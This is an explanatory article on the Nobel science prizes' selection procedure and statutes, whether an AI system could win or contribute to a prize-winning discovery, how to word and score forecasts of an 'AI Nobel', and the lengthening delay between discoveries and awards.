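# Nobel Prize rules, award delays and forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries by AI

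## How the science prizes are awarded and what "Nobel-level" can mean

The Nobel Prizes are yearly awards that the Swedish engineer Alfred Nobel endowed in his will of November 1895. The will names five fields, and the prizes in three of them (physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine) are the science prizes. Much of the public treats them as the measure of a great discovery, which is probably why people who build artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe how capable they expect their systems to become. In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, challenged researchers to develop a system that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* gives the target date as 2050, and other people have since named much earlier dates. Judging such predictions requires knowing how the prize works and exactly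 what the forecaster expects to happen.

### One prize, from invitation to ceremony

Two institutions in Stockholm choose the science laureates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards the physics and chemistry prizes. The Nobel Assembly, a body of 50 professors at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university, awards the medicine prize. For each prize, a small Nobel Committee reviews the candidates and proposes laureates, then the Academy or the Assembly votes.

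Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), Halzen first argued in 1988 that light sensors in the ice at the South Pole could track neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole Earth almost without a trace. The detector, a cubic kilometre of ice known as IceCube, was completed in 2011. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates its first detections of high-energy neutrinos to 2013. The discovery was therefore thirteen years old when the Academy voted on it, and the formal procedure accounts for only about one of those years.

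About 3,000 letters inviting nominations for the physics prize go out to researchers around the world every September and October, according to *I helped select the Nobel laureates in physics*, an article in The Conversation by a member of the physics committee. Former laureates, physics professors in the Nordic countries and members of the Academy always get one, while the other invitations rotate among people and universities. Nobody can nominate themselves, and uninvited proposals do not count. Nominations for the 2026 prize had to reach the committee by 31 January 2026. The nominations usually include 250 to 350 names, since several nominators often pick the same person, according to an older description by Nobel Prize Outreach, which runs the prizes' website.

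The committee and the Academy spend the rest of the year narrowing that list. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nomination and selection of physics laureates*, outside experts assess the preliminary candidates' work from March to May, and from June to August the committee writes a report that all its members sign. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process* describes a committee with nominally five voting members and a few co-opted ones, which holds around ten full-day meetings a year. In September the committee sends its report to the Academy's physics class (its section of physicists), which can ask for changes or put forward a different proposal. The whole Academy meets to vote in early October, and members may still raise other names at that meeting. The decision is made by majority and cannot be appealed. The Secretary General then telephones the winner,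 and the prize is announced at noon the same day, which in 2026 was 6 October. The prize, presented at a ceremony on 10 December, the anniversary of Nobel's death, consists of a medal, a diploma and, this year, 12 million Swedish kronor.

Chemistry follows the same process, with its own committee and class. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nomination and selection of medicine laureates*, medicine has the same deadline, but its committee reports directly to the Nobel Assembly, which votes on the first Monday in October.

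This calendar limits any forecast about winning a prize. Even if the committee acted at once, a discovery that first appears in February 2027 could not win before October 2028, because it would have missed the 2027 nominations. Outsiders also cannot follow a candidate's progress. Under the statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages Nobel's money and the rules common to all the prizes, nominations and expert opinions stay closed for at least 50 years after the decision. If a professor nominated an AI system's discovery in January 2026, the nomination would not become public before 2076.

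All three science prizes reward a particular discovery or advance. The medicine prize goes to discoveries that have changed the scientific paradigm and are of great benefit to humankind, and it explicitly excludes lifetime achievement and scientific leadership. *Scientific American* reports that Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, looks for a discovery that is useful, has great impact and opens a door to further understanding. Johan Åqvist, who joined the same committee in 2015, describes similar criteria in Uppsala University's *It must be a game-changer* (2025). He praises metal-organic frameworks, the subject of the 2025 chemistry prize, as a completely new type of material that already has many applications. Nobody can judge these qualities on the day a paper comes out, because usefulness and impact only become clear from what other people later do with the result.

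### Four meanings of an "AI Nobel"

Someone who predicts that AI will get a Nobel may have any of four events in mind. The most literal is AI as laureate, in which the Academy or the Assembly names an AI system itself as a winner. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022), a question on a site that collects probability estimates from the public, is worded this way. The obstacle here is legal, and better technology would not remove it. Only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible at present, according to Scientific American. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini, in the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024), wondered how to interpret the word "person" in Nobel's will, given that the peace prize can go to institutions.

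A prize for an AI's discovery would go to people for something an AI system found, or largely found. On *Scientific American*'s reading of the 2024 awards, this has not happened yet, because that year's two AI-related prizes honoured the science of building AI systems. The physics prize went to pioneers of artificial neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and half of the chemistry prize went to researchers behind AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

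It is hard to say how much of the work the machine must have done for this second event to count. Kitano's challenge requires research performed "fully or highly autonomously". Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, takes that to include deciding which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, argued in an interview with Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that a truly creative scientist also has to recognise which finding is worthwhile and show how it will change science. By that standard, if a system produces a thousand candidate answers and a person spots the momentous one, the discovery is the person's. Unclear credit can also keep a finding from winning a prize. Pernilla Wittung-Stafshede, a member of the chemistry committee, says in Rice University's *Rice's Wittung-Stafshede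 discusses role with Nobel committee for chemistry* that a topic may not qualify when too many people could be its originator or a controversy remains open. A result that a model's developers, its users and an outside laboratory could all claim seems likely to have this problem.

"Nobel-level" can also describe a discovery as important as those that win the science prizes, whether or not it ever wins one. Wittung-Stafshede acknowledges that many deserving discoveries go without the award. Kitano's challenge fits this meaning because the discovery must be worthy of a prize but need not receive one.

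Forecasters do not always distinguish a Nobel-level discovery from an actual prize. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a lecture in May 2026 that an AI system working with humans would make a "Nobel prize-winning" discovery within 12 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*. A discovery made after the lecture could not win a prize within those months, because the only announcements in that period were those of October 2026 and nominations for them had closed in January. Clark presumably meant that the discovery would come within the year and that the prize could come later. Checking that forecast requires either waiting for the prize, possibly for decades, or having somebody judge the discovery's level without it.

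The last meaning, Nobel-winner ability, refers to a system's intellectual skill, which it might have without having discovered anything. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) described "powerful AI" as having, among other properties, intellectual capabilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The company expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Its examples of disciplines are biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and the last three have no Nobel Prize. Because the comparison is to laureates' talent, a prize decision could not confirm or refute the claim.

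The four can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system running a robotic laboratory works out why nerve cells die in Parkinson's disease. It chooses the question, plans the experiments and interprets the results with very little human help. By 2034 doctors have a treatment based on the finding. The system is useless outside neurobiology. In 2047 the Nobel Assembly awards the medicine prize for the finding to the two scientists who built the laboratory.

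| Meaning of "AI Nobel" | At the end of 2035 | At the end of 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as laureate | False | False |
| Prize for an AI's discovery | False | True |
| Nobel-level discovery | True | True |
| Nobel-winner ability across most disciplines | False | False |

A prediction of "an AI Nobel by 2035" would be right in one row and wrong in three. People might have disputed even that one success in 2031, before a treatment existed. The result in the bottom row depends on the phrase "across most disciplines". A forecaster who required only a laureate's skill in a single field could fairly mark that row true.

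### Dated forecasts and resolution rules

A dated forecast is a prediction that an event will happen by a given time, such as "an AI system will make a Nobel-level discovery by the end of 2030." "AI will transform science" is not a dated forecast because it has no deadline. To be testable, a dated forecast also needs a resolution rule, which is a written test, fixed in advance, that somebody will use to judge the forecast true or false. A usable rule specifies which source or judge decides and covers foreseeable borderline cases.

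Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* before 2030 shows that a question about a well-chosen event is easy to resolve. The creators were identifiable, the deadline was clear, and the Academy publishes the winners' names. After the 2024 chemistry prize, the site could resolve the question as Yes without anyone having to decide how important AlphaFold was or whether a machine had discovered anything.

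Manifold's *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, a question on a play-money betting site, required work worthy of a Nobel Prize "in a legitimate field" and ruled out obscure theorems. Traders then argued about whether existing work, AlphaFold, already met the test, rather than about what would happen in the future. One took AlphaFold's Breakthrough Prize, a $3 million science award, as a sign of roughly Nobel quality, but admitted not knowing how the two awards' criteria differ. Another thought the question should perhaps have resolved positively already, and there was a request for clearer criteria.

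That matters because scoring a forecast means comparing a probability with an outcome. One common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who in 2023 gave a 70% probability to a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI before 2030 would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the judge accepts AlphaFold. If the judge rejects it and nothing else qualifies, the score would be (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, more than five times as bad, though the forecast and the facts are the same. Without a rule for what counts, o has no definite value, and the forecaster can either claim success or blame bad luck.

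A vague question also causes problems before its deadline, because it is unclear what event a forecast refers to. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether a forecasting question about an AI-created song covered songs that humans wrote and an AI voice sang, or lyrics that an AI drafted and people then edited. The commenter's own estimate ranged from about 80% down to 5% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the criteria were one click away. If two AI researchers give 80% and 5% for a Nobel-worthy discovery by some year, they may disagree deeply about AI or may just be interpreting "Nobel-worthy" differently.

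When an event is hard to define precisely, the rule for resolving a forecast can name judges instead. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council", a group that would look at the evidence and make a subjective judgement. The council's decision lets the forecast be scored, but forecasters are then partly predicting how the council will judge, and somebody has to find people willing to serve on it.

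Can the Nobel Prize serve as the test of a dated forecast about AI, and if not, what can? The October announcements would settle whether an AI has become a laureate. They would be less reliable for showing whether a prize was awarded for an AI's discovery, because a citation names people and an achievement and need not say how much of the work a machine did. If the forecast is that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery, the result would depend on when two Swedish institutions act and what they choose, rather than on how important the work is. A discovery that has not won by the deadline might still win later.

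## What the will and the statutes allow

Alfred Nobel gave instructions for all five prizes in one paragraph of his will and left most practical questions open. According to the Nobel Foundation's *Alfred Nobel's will*, his family opposed the plan and the institutions he had chosen refused to carry it out, so the first prizes came only in 1901. By then the Nobel Foundation had statutes, which interpret the will and fill its gaps. The prize-awarding bodies also have their own regulations. An AI system could become a laureate only if all of these documents allowed it. People who hope to win for something an AI system discovered have to satisfy the same documents, but they face far fewer obstacles.

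### Which discoveries qualify

The will, reproduced in §1 of the Nobel Foundation's statutes, gives one share of the yearly income to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention" in physics. The chemistry share is for a discovery or improvement, and the medicine share only for a discovery. A strict reading would let a new instrument win in physics but not in medicine. The Nobel Assembly seems to read the will loosely. Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes optogenetics, the subject of the 2026 award, as a method for showing how nerve cells shape memories, feelings and behaviour. However, two of the three winners did discover the protein behind it. A research method that an AI system devised could probably qualify in the same way.

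Mathematics, computer science and the earth sciences have no Nobel Prize, as Hunt points out in *The problem with Nobel's 'rule of three'*. The Jakarta Post's *Five things to know about the Nobel prizes* (2019) says mathematics was left out because the applied sciences were in favour at the time and the benefit of mathematics to humanity was less obvious than it is today. An AI system's proof of a theorem, however famous, would not meet the terms of the will unless it also settled something in physics or chemistry. The boundaries of physics do shift a little, because the Academy decides what belongs to the field. Its 2024 physics prize went to work on artificial neural networks that many people would classify as computer science.

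Nobel wanted to reward benefits conferred "during the preceding year". Halzen's discovery was thirteen years old when it won, which §2 of the statutes permits. That section reserves the prizes for the most recent achievements and admits older work only if its significance has become apparent recently. The prize for the Higgs boson went to much older work. Six physicists published papers in 1964 on a mechanism that could explain why particles have mass, according to *'God particle' discovery poses Nobel dilemma* (Le Roux and Banguet, 2012). In July 2012 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced a particle that looked like the one the theory predicted. Two of the six, François Englert and Peter Higgs, won in October 2013, 49 years after the theory was published but only fifteen months after CERN announced the evidence for it.

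Nothing in §2 sets a minimum wait. If the Academy rewarded an AI system's discovery at the first opportunity, it would be closer to Nobel's wishes than it usually is. However, §5 can delay an award because it requires a work to have shown its outstanding importance "by experience or expert scrutiny". The theoretical physicist John Ellis correctly predicted to Le Roux and Banguet that the Higgs would not win in 2012, reasoning that the evidence had come late in the year and was not yet certain. The two tests are alternatives, so a committee could in principle accept expert opinion on a discovery that nobody has yet put to use. Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, does not expect AI to shorten the wait much. He told Grove that even if a new technique immediately answered questions that people had been asking for 30 years, one would still need to know that it was not "just a flash in the pan".

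If no candidate meets the standard of §5, the prize-awarding body holds the money over for a year, and if no candidate meets it the next year either, the money goes into the Foundation's restricted funds. Applying the standard takes judgement, and the committee and the Academy can disagree about the same invention. In *Inside the Nobels* (Johnston, 2019), Lars Brink, who chaired the physics committee in 2013, recounts that in 1956 the committee meant to reward the 1947 invention of the transistor, but then decided that this was too early and recommended giving no prize. The Academy overruled the committee and gave the prize to William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain.

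Under §3, a written work must also have appeared in print or in another form that the prize-awarding body accepts, which presumably rules out a finding that a company keeps as a trade secret. Under §7, nominations must be in writing. An AI system could draft the case for its own discovery, but an invited scientist would have to submit it.

### Three living people at most

Under §4 of the statutes, a prize may cover at most two works, and at most three people may share it. The will uses the singular "person" throughout and doesn't mention a limit of three, though news reports sometimes attribute that limit to Nobel. In a settlement in 1898, Nobel's executors and heirs agreed that a prize could not be divided into more than three parts. An early English translation of the statutes, in FromThePage's *Letter to May Wright Sewall*, lets "two or several" people share a prize for joint work, so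 the cap on people looks like a later addition.

Peter Brzezinski, the secretary of the chemistry committee, told Hunt in 2023 that there were no plans to change the three-person limit, and that the committee cannot propose a prize if it fails to narrow a discovery down to a few scientists. The limit would matter even if an AI system could win. If a biologist posed a question, an engineer built the AI system that answered it, and a chemist confirmed the answer in the laboratory, there would be four candidates including the system, and one would have to be left out.

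The statutes also exclude the dead. The original rule, as translated on FromThePage, made an exception for anyone who died after a proper proposal had reached the prize-awarding body. Two people won posthumously while this exception was in force, neither of them for science. The Swedish poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt received the literature prize in 1931, and Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, received the peace prize in 1961 after dying in a plane crash that year. Since 1974, according to the Nobel Foundation's *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Literature*, a person who has died can receive the prize only if the death came after the announcement.

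The stricter rule was tested on 3 October 2011, when the Nobel Assembly announced at 11.30 a.m. that Ralph Steinman, a cell biologist at Rockefeller University in New York, was one of three winners of the medicine prize. Three hours later the university's president informed the Assembly that Steinman had died on 30 September. Read literally, §4 made his work ineligible, because he had died before the Assembly voted. The Foundation's Board met that afternoon and let the award stand. The Nobel Foundation's *Ralph Steinman remains Nobel Laureate* (2011) explains that the Board took the rule's purpose to be preventing deliberate awards to dead people. The Assembly had acted in good faith, and the Board thought the case was more like that of a laureate who dies between the announcement and the ceremony.

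So the Board will depart from a clause's wording where its purpose seems to require it. The exclusion of the dead also applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. Robert Brout, who with Englert was the first to publish on the Higgs mechanism, died in 2011, and Englert still won in 2013. A contributor who cannot be a laureate evidently does not disqualify the others, which should help anyone who hopes to win for work done jointly with a machine.

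### Whether an institution can win

Under §4, each prize-awarding body may decide whether its own prize can go to "an institution or association", and the bodies have made different choices. Scientific American's summary, that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible, is therefore correct that people must be living but overstates the eligibility of organisations.

The Norwegian Nobel Committee has awarded the peace prize to organisations many times, including in 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shared it with Al Gore. Under §12 of the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet*, the Nobel Assembly does not consider proposals to give the medicine prize to an institution or society. The Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, which cover physics and chemistry, contain no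 rule on whether organisations can win. Anders Bárány, then a senior adviser at the Nobel museum, told Cartwright (2008) that the Academy had discussed the question in 1900 and still had not decided. He would have bet "a considerable sum" that it would one day reward a large collaboration.

The bet looked good in 2013, after thousands of physicists at CERN had helped find the Higgs boson. The year before, the physics committee's secretary, Lars Bergström, had told Le Roux and Banguet that nothing prevented a prize to an organisation, but that it was not the custom in the sciences. The 2013 citation named CERN and its ATLAS and CMS detectors, but the prize went to the two theorists. Bárány called this "incredibly unjust", according to The Local (2013), which noted that no organisation had ever won a Nobel Prize other than the peace prize. The custom still held in 2026, when the Academy honoured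 Halzen rather than the collaboration that runs IceCube.

Members of the Academy disagreed in public about what the documents permit. Hans Ryde, a physicist at Lund University, thought the decision "dead simple", because the will does not mention institutions. Per Carlson, of the Royal Institute of Technology, thought organisations should be eligible now that thousands of people work on one experiment. The will also leaves the peace prize to "the person" who has done the most for fraternity between nations, yet organisations have won it, so it is hard to see why that word must exclude them from the Academy's prizes. The more serious objection is practical. Looking back in 2019, Brink told Johnston that the Academy was hesitant to admit organisations: "We don't want 5000 people calling themselves Nobel laureates."

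If the Academy allowed organizations to win, the company or laboratory that ran an AI system could receive the prize, but the organization would be the laureate rather than the system. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies heavily on computer models, but its share of the peace prize went to the panel itself.

### Whether an AI could count as a person

The institution clause allows an argument by analogy, which is behind Cristianini's question in the University of Bath article. If institutions can win, perhaps other non-human entities can too. Several points support this argument. None of the documents mentions machines, so none explicitly excludes them. Nobel wrote the will in Swedish, and the English "the person who" translates *den som*, which is closer to "the one who". The statutes already give "the preceding year" a meaning that Nobel would hardly have recognised,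 and reading "person" broadly might seem no bolder. Brink's worry about 5,000 laureates would not apply, since a single system would count as one winner.

Several provisions do take a human winner for granted, but most of them would cause an AI system less trouble than one might think.

| Provision | What it presupposes | Could an AI system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Will: the worthiest candidate wins, "whether he be a Scandinavian or not" | A nationality | Yes, because nationality does not count |
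| §4: no prize for work by someone since deceased | A winner who can die | Unclear: a company may retire or delete a model, and no clause covers that |
| §7: no personal applications | A candidate who might apply | Yes, if a qualified person nominates the system |
| §9: the winner cashes the cheque before 1 October of the next year | A winner who can own money | Probably not without a human or a company acting for it |
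| §9: the winner gives a lecture within six months, whenever possible | A speaker | Yes |

The prize money is less of an obstacle than it looks, because under §9 it returns to the Foundation's funds if the winner declines the prize or doesn't cash it. Jean-Paul Sartre declined the literature prize in 1964, and the Nobel Foundation still lists it under his name.

The strongest argument against an AI laureate comes from the institution clause in §4, which gives each prize-awarding body an express power to admit organisations. That power would be unnecessary if "person" already covered any entity that can do good work. The sensible reading is that a winner must be a human being unless a clause provides otherwise, and no clause does so for AI systems. Calling a group of AI agents an association would still leave the question of whether its members are persons.

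The Board's handling of Steinman's case also suggests, though less firmly, that only humans can win. If officials read the rules by their purpose, they would most naturally conclude that a prize to "the person" is meant to honour and pay human benefactors. Somebody could reply that Nobel's main purpose was to reward the greatest benefit to humankind, whoever or whatever confers it. That reply has some merit, but the Academy would have to be willing to act on it, and the one relevant statement by an insider suggests that it is not. In The Debrief's *Beyond Human Achievement* (2024), the astrophysicist Avi Loeb recalls asking Heiner Linke, a Nobel Committee member, whether the prize could ever recognise a machine with superhuman intelligence for a scientific breakthrough. Linke answered that the language of the prize restricts it to human recipients. This is Loeb's report of a remark at an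 online forum, not a ruling by the Academy, but it agrees with the better reading of the text.

If it wanted to, the Academy could probably make an award that the text does not support. Nobel Prize Outreach describes the eligible candidates for physics only as those whom invited people have nominated, so nothing would stop an invited professor from nominating an AI system. Nobody could appeal against the decision, and §10 forbids the Academy to record or reveal any disagreement among those who made it. The Academy's own regulations can also extend the fifty years of secrecy, because it generally does not release material about a named person's research while that person is alive.

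### People who win for an AI's work

The other possibility, awarding people a prize for an AI's discovery, needs no new reading of "person". But the will rewards the person who has *made* the discovery. If an AI system chose the problem, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, a purist could argue that no person made the discovery, so nobody can win.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes its task as finding the key person or persons who were "the vital driving force" behind a discovery. Someone who built an AI system, or chose the right problem for it, could fit that description without having done most of the thinking. The statutes don't limit how much of the work an instrument or program may do. The Academy is also used to giving the prize to a few people for work that many did. The main papers on the detection of gravitational waves had almost 1,000 authors, Hunt notes,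 and three people shared the 2017 physics prize for it.

The Academy has credited contributors who cannot win. Its 2011 physics citation described the three winners, who had discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, as members of their research teams, and in 2013 the Academy named CERN's detectors. A future citation could name an AI system in the same way. The winners could not then make the system a laureate by passing the prize to it, because a Nobel Prize cannot be transferred. *Nobel Body Reaffirms Prize Integrity Rules* (News First, 2026) reports that the Foundation repeated this rule in January 2026.

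Loeb objects that once machines outperform human scientists, the science prizes will become a "management recognition award" for the people who coordinated the machines and harvested the results. That may be a fair complaint about the prize's future prestige, but it implies that those managers could win under the present rules.

### What an amendment would require

Making AI systems eligible beyond doubt would require changing the statutes under the procedure in §23. Any of the prize-awarding bodies, their trustees or the Foundation's Board may propose a change. The trustees, fifteen people elected by the prize-awarding bodies, give an opinion on any proposal they did not make themselves, and then the bodies vote. The Academy of Sciences has two votes, while the Nobel Assembly, the Swedish Academy (which awards the literature prize) and the Norwegian Nobel Committee have one each. A proposal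 needs at least three of the five votes, so the Academy of Sciences needs the support of one other body, and the other three bodies together can pass a proposal without it. A change that concerns only one body's interests also needs that body's approval. An amendment admitting AI systems to the physics and chemistry prizes alone would therefore need the approval of the Academy of Sciences and the vote of at least one other body.

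The Foundation's seven-member Board then votes in accordance with the Swedish Foundations Act, and at least four members must take part. If a party does not respond within four months, the decision can go ahead without its response.

The Academy's regulations for physics and chemistry might need changing too. Under §14, the two Nobel Committees first give a joint opinion, and so do the Academy's physics and chemistry classes. The Academy then decides and sends the change to the Board for confirmation. Some changes also need permission from the National Board of Trade, a Swedish government agency.

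Amending the statutes would not change the will, which §1 obliges the Foundation to observe. The statutes could only interpret it, as they already do with "the preceding year". Nobel's heirs would have trouble objecting, because in the 1898 settlement they gave up, for themselves and their descendants, the right to protest against later interpretations of the will or additions to it. They reserved a few principles, including the division into three prizes at most, but none about who or what may win.

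Admitting institutions would be much easier. For physics and chemistry, the Academy could use the power it has always had under §4. For medicine, the sentence forbidding institutional winners would have to be removed from the Nobel Assembly's statutes. Loeb's proposal of a separate prize for AI systems would avoid the word "person". The economics prize is a precedent for adding a prize that Nobel never asked for. Sweden's central bank set it up in his memory, and it has had its own statutes since 1968.

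## How long discoveries have waited for a prize

Science prize winners in the decade before 2023 had waited an average of about 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, with physics in between. *Nature* calculated these figures, and Scientific American reprinted them in September 2023 in *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. The average wait across the three science prizes had nearly doubled in 60 years. The Nobel statutes allow such long waits but do not require them.

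An award lag is the year of the prize minus the year of the discovery. The year of the discovery is often a matter of judgement.

### Dating a discovery

A prize citation describes an achievement in a phrase and does not list papers, so anyone measuring award lags has to choose the papers. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) looked up the year of each laureate's discovery on the Nobel Foundation's website. Where the year was unclear, they used the laureate's publication most relevant to the prize. In *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, James (2025) used a broader list of 712 papers published between 1887 and 2010. Its compilers included papers that laureates cited in their Nobel lectures, and others from around the same time as the prize-winning work. The average lag on that list is 18.2 years in physics, 16.0 in chemistry and 16.7 in medicine.

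The average wait depends on the date from which it is measured. Scientific American dated chemistry prizes from the earliest key research and found an average of 21 years, with a range from 1 to 49. The five-year difference from James's figure is probably due partly to the choice of date and partly to the period covered, because the average prize in James's chemistry sample was in 1974. For physics, *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (Gingras and Wallace, 2008) cites an average of about 12 years, a third less than James's. All of these averages are far below Nature's figures for recent winners because they cover most of the prize's history, including the early decades when waits were short.

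In physics, one group may predict something that another group finds decades later, as happened with the Higgs boson. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) shows that this pattern is common. The physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 honoured 71 separate achievements, and 33 of them were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property of a known kind. In 14 of those 33 cases, physicists were looking for something that theory had predicted. The other 19 were surprises that physicists then had to explain.

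| Type of discovery | Median years from correct theory to prize | Median years from observation to prize |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted (14) | 52 | 7 |
| Surprising (19) | 15.5 | 20 |

For the predicted discoveries, most of the 52 years passed between theory and observation, a median gap of 38 years. After the observation, the Academy typically took seven years to award the prize.

The measured lag between a discovery and its prize can depend on whom the Academy chooses. In 1984 it honoured experimenters for finding the W and Z particles, and in 2013 it honoured theorists for predicting the Higgs boson. If it had instead chosen the people who found the Higgs boson, a data set based on the winners' own papers would show a lag of one year instead of 49. Lags can also differ widely within a single line of research. James Cronin and Val Fitch observed a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter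 in 1964 and won in 1980, 16 years later. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained the effect in 1973, but experiments did not fully confirm their model until 2001. They won in 2008, 35 years after the explanation and seven after the confirmation.

### How fast the wait has grown

Becattini and colleagues modelled the growth of the award lag with an exponential curve:

Δ(t) = c·exp(αt)

Here Δ is the award lag, t is the year of the prize, c is a constant and α is the yearly rate of growth. They estimated α at 0.012 ± 0.002 in physics and 0.008 in both chemistry and medicine. The lag doubles after d years, where exp(αd) = 2, so d = ln 2/α. For physics that is 0.693/0.012, or about 58 years, with a range of 50 to 69 years from the stated margin. For chemistry and medicine it is about 87 years.

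They preferred an exponential curve because a straight line deviated systematically from the data. Straight lines fitted to successive periods became steeper in all three fields. They add that a straight line would lead to essentially the same conclusions, which is reasonable for the past century but not for projections to 2100.

Their second method avoids averages. They sorted prizes by whether the lag was longer than a set number of years, and used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a quick prize changes with time:

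Pr(Δ < T | t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(μ + νt)))

T is the cut-off, for example 20 years, and the data determine μ and ν. If ν is negative, prizes within T years are becoming rarer. This method is less sensitive to disputes about when a discovery was made, because changing the date by two years matters only if the lag is close to the cut-off.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
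|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

*Scientists sound alarm over long wait for Nobel prize* (Harmsen, 2014) quotes a letter to Nature by several of the same researchers that gives the last figure in the table as 45% rather than 49%. The change since 1940 is large with either number. Before the Second World War, physics laureates had usually made their discovery within the previous ten years, but since 1985 that has been true of about one physics prize in seven.

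More recent figures show no sign of the growth levelling off. Nature's *Scientists are waiting longer than ever to receive a Nobel*, the original of the 2023 article, cites a 2022 study that gives averages by decade. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, the average lag rose from 12 to 28 years in physics, from 16 to 30 in chemistry and from 13 to 29 in medicine. This is growth of 1.1% to 1.4% a year, faster than the 2014 model in chemistry and medicine, though the rate depends a good deal on which two decades are compared. The 29 years for medicine is also three more than Nature's own figure for a decade that mostly overlaps, so an average award lag is probably accurate to within a few years at best.

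### The 2025 and 2026 prizes

All six of the latest science prizes honoured work that took several steps or several people, so each has more than one defensible lag.

| Prize | First key step | Last key step | Award lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 | 1984 | 1985 | 40 to 41 |
| Chemistry 2025 | 1989 | 2003 | 22 to 36 |
| Medicine 2025 | 1995 | 2003 | 22 to 30 |
| Physics 2026 | 1988 | 2013 | 13 to 38 |
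| Chemistry 2026 | 1986 | 2003 | 23 to 40 |
| Medicine 2026 | before 2005 | 2005 | 21 or more |

The 2025 physics prize went to John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis for experiments showing quantum effects in an electrical circuit large enough to hold in the hand. The chemistry prize was for the development of metal-organic frameworks, which began with Richard Robson's work in 1989. The medicine prize was for research on a class of immune cells that restrain other immune cells. Shimon Sakaguchi reported on these cells in 1995, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell found a crucial gene in 2001, and Sakaguchi connected the two findings in 2003.

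The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) sets out the steps that led to that year's chemistry prize. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and ordinary reactions produce equal amounts of each. In 1986 Henri Kagan found a way to get a much larger excess of one form than chemists had thought possible. In 1995 Kenso Soai published the design of a reaction that might yield only one form, and in 2003 he made it do so. The first step towards the medicine prize is harder to date. According to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), Karl Deisseroth's team showed in 2005 that flashes of blue light could trigger signals in nerve cells from rats. Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel had identified the light-sensitive protein before that, so they waited more than 21 years.

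Shoba (2026), in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*, puts all three of this year's waits at two to four decades. For physics, that is true only when counting from Halzen's 1988 proposal, not from the first detections in 2013. Across the six prizes, the average wait is at least 34 years from the first step and about 23 years from the last. Even counting from the last step, five of the six waits were longer than 20 years, a higher share than in the whole period after 1985. Six prizes are too few to show that the trend has steepened.

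### Why the wait has grown

Committees need time to find out whether a result is right. Sven Lidin, then chair of the chemistry committee, told Harmsen that work that opens up a field typically takes about 20 years to win a prize. He pointed out that many amazing claims turn out to be less amazing than everyone thought. Harmsen's example is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists announced that they could produce nuclear reactions at close to room temperature, and 25 years later nobody had confirmed the claim.

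Schindler's medians are good evidence that this caution matters. A predicted discovery is complete when somebody observes it, and a surprising one when somebody explains it correctly. From then on, the Academy took a median of 7 years to reward predicted discoveries and 15.5 years to reward surprising ones. The two waits should be equal if the Academy simply worked through a list of candidates in order. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz, for example, made a surprising discovery in 1995 when they found a planet the size of Jupiter orbiting very close to another star, where theory said that no such planet could form. Many astronomers suspected star spots or pulsations instead, and the prize came only in 2019. In only one of the 33 cases, the Academy rewarded a phenomenon that nobody had yet explained correctly. This was high-temperature superconductivity, which physicists discovered in 1986 and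 the Academy honoured in 1987.

The difference may have other explanations. Predicted particles may be more famous by the time they are found, and 14 and 19 cases are small samples. The need to check results also explains the wait itself better than its growth. It would explain the growth if discoveries had become harder to confirm. That seems plausible for particle physics, which now needs machines on the scale of CERN's, but it is less obvious for chemistry.

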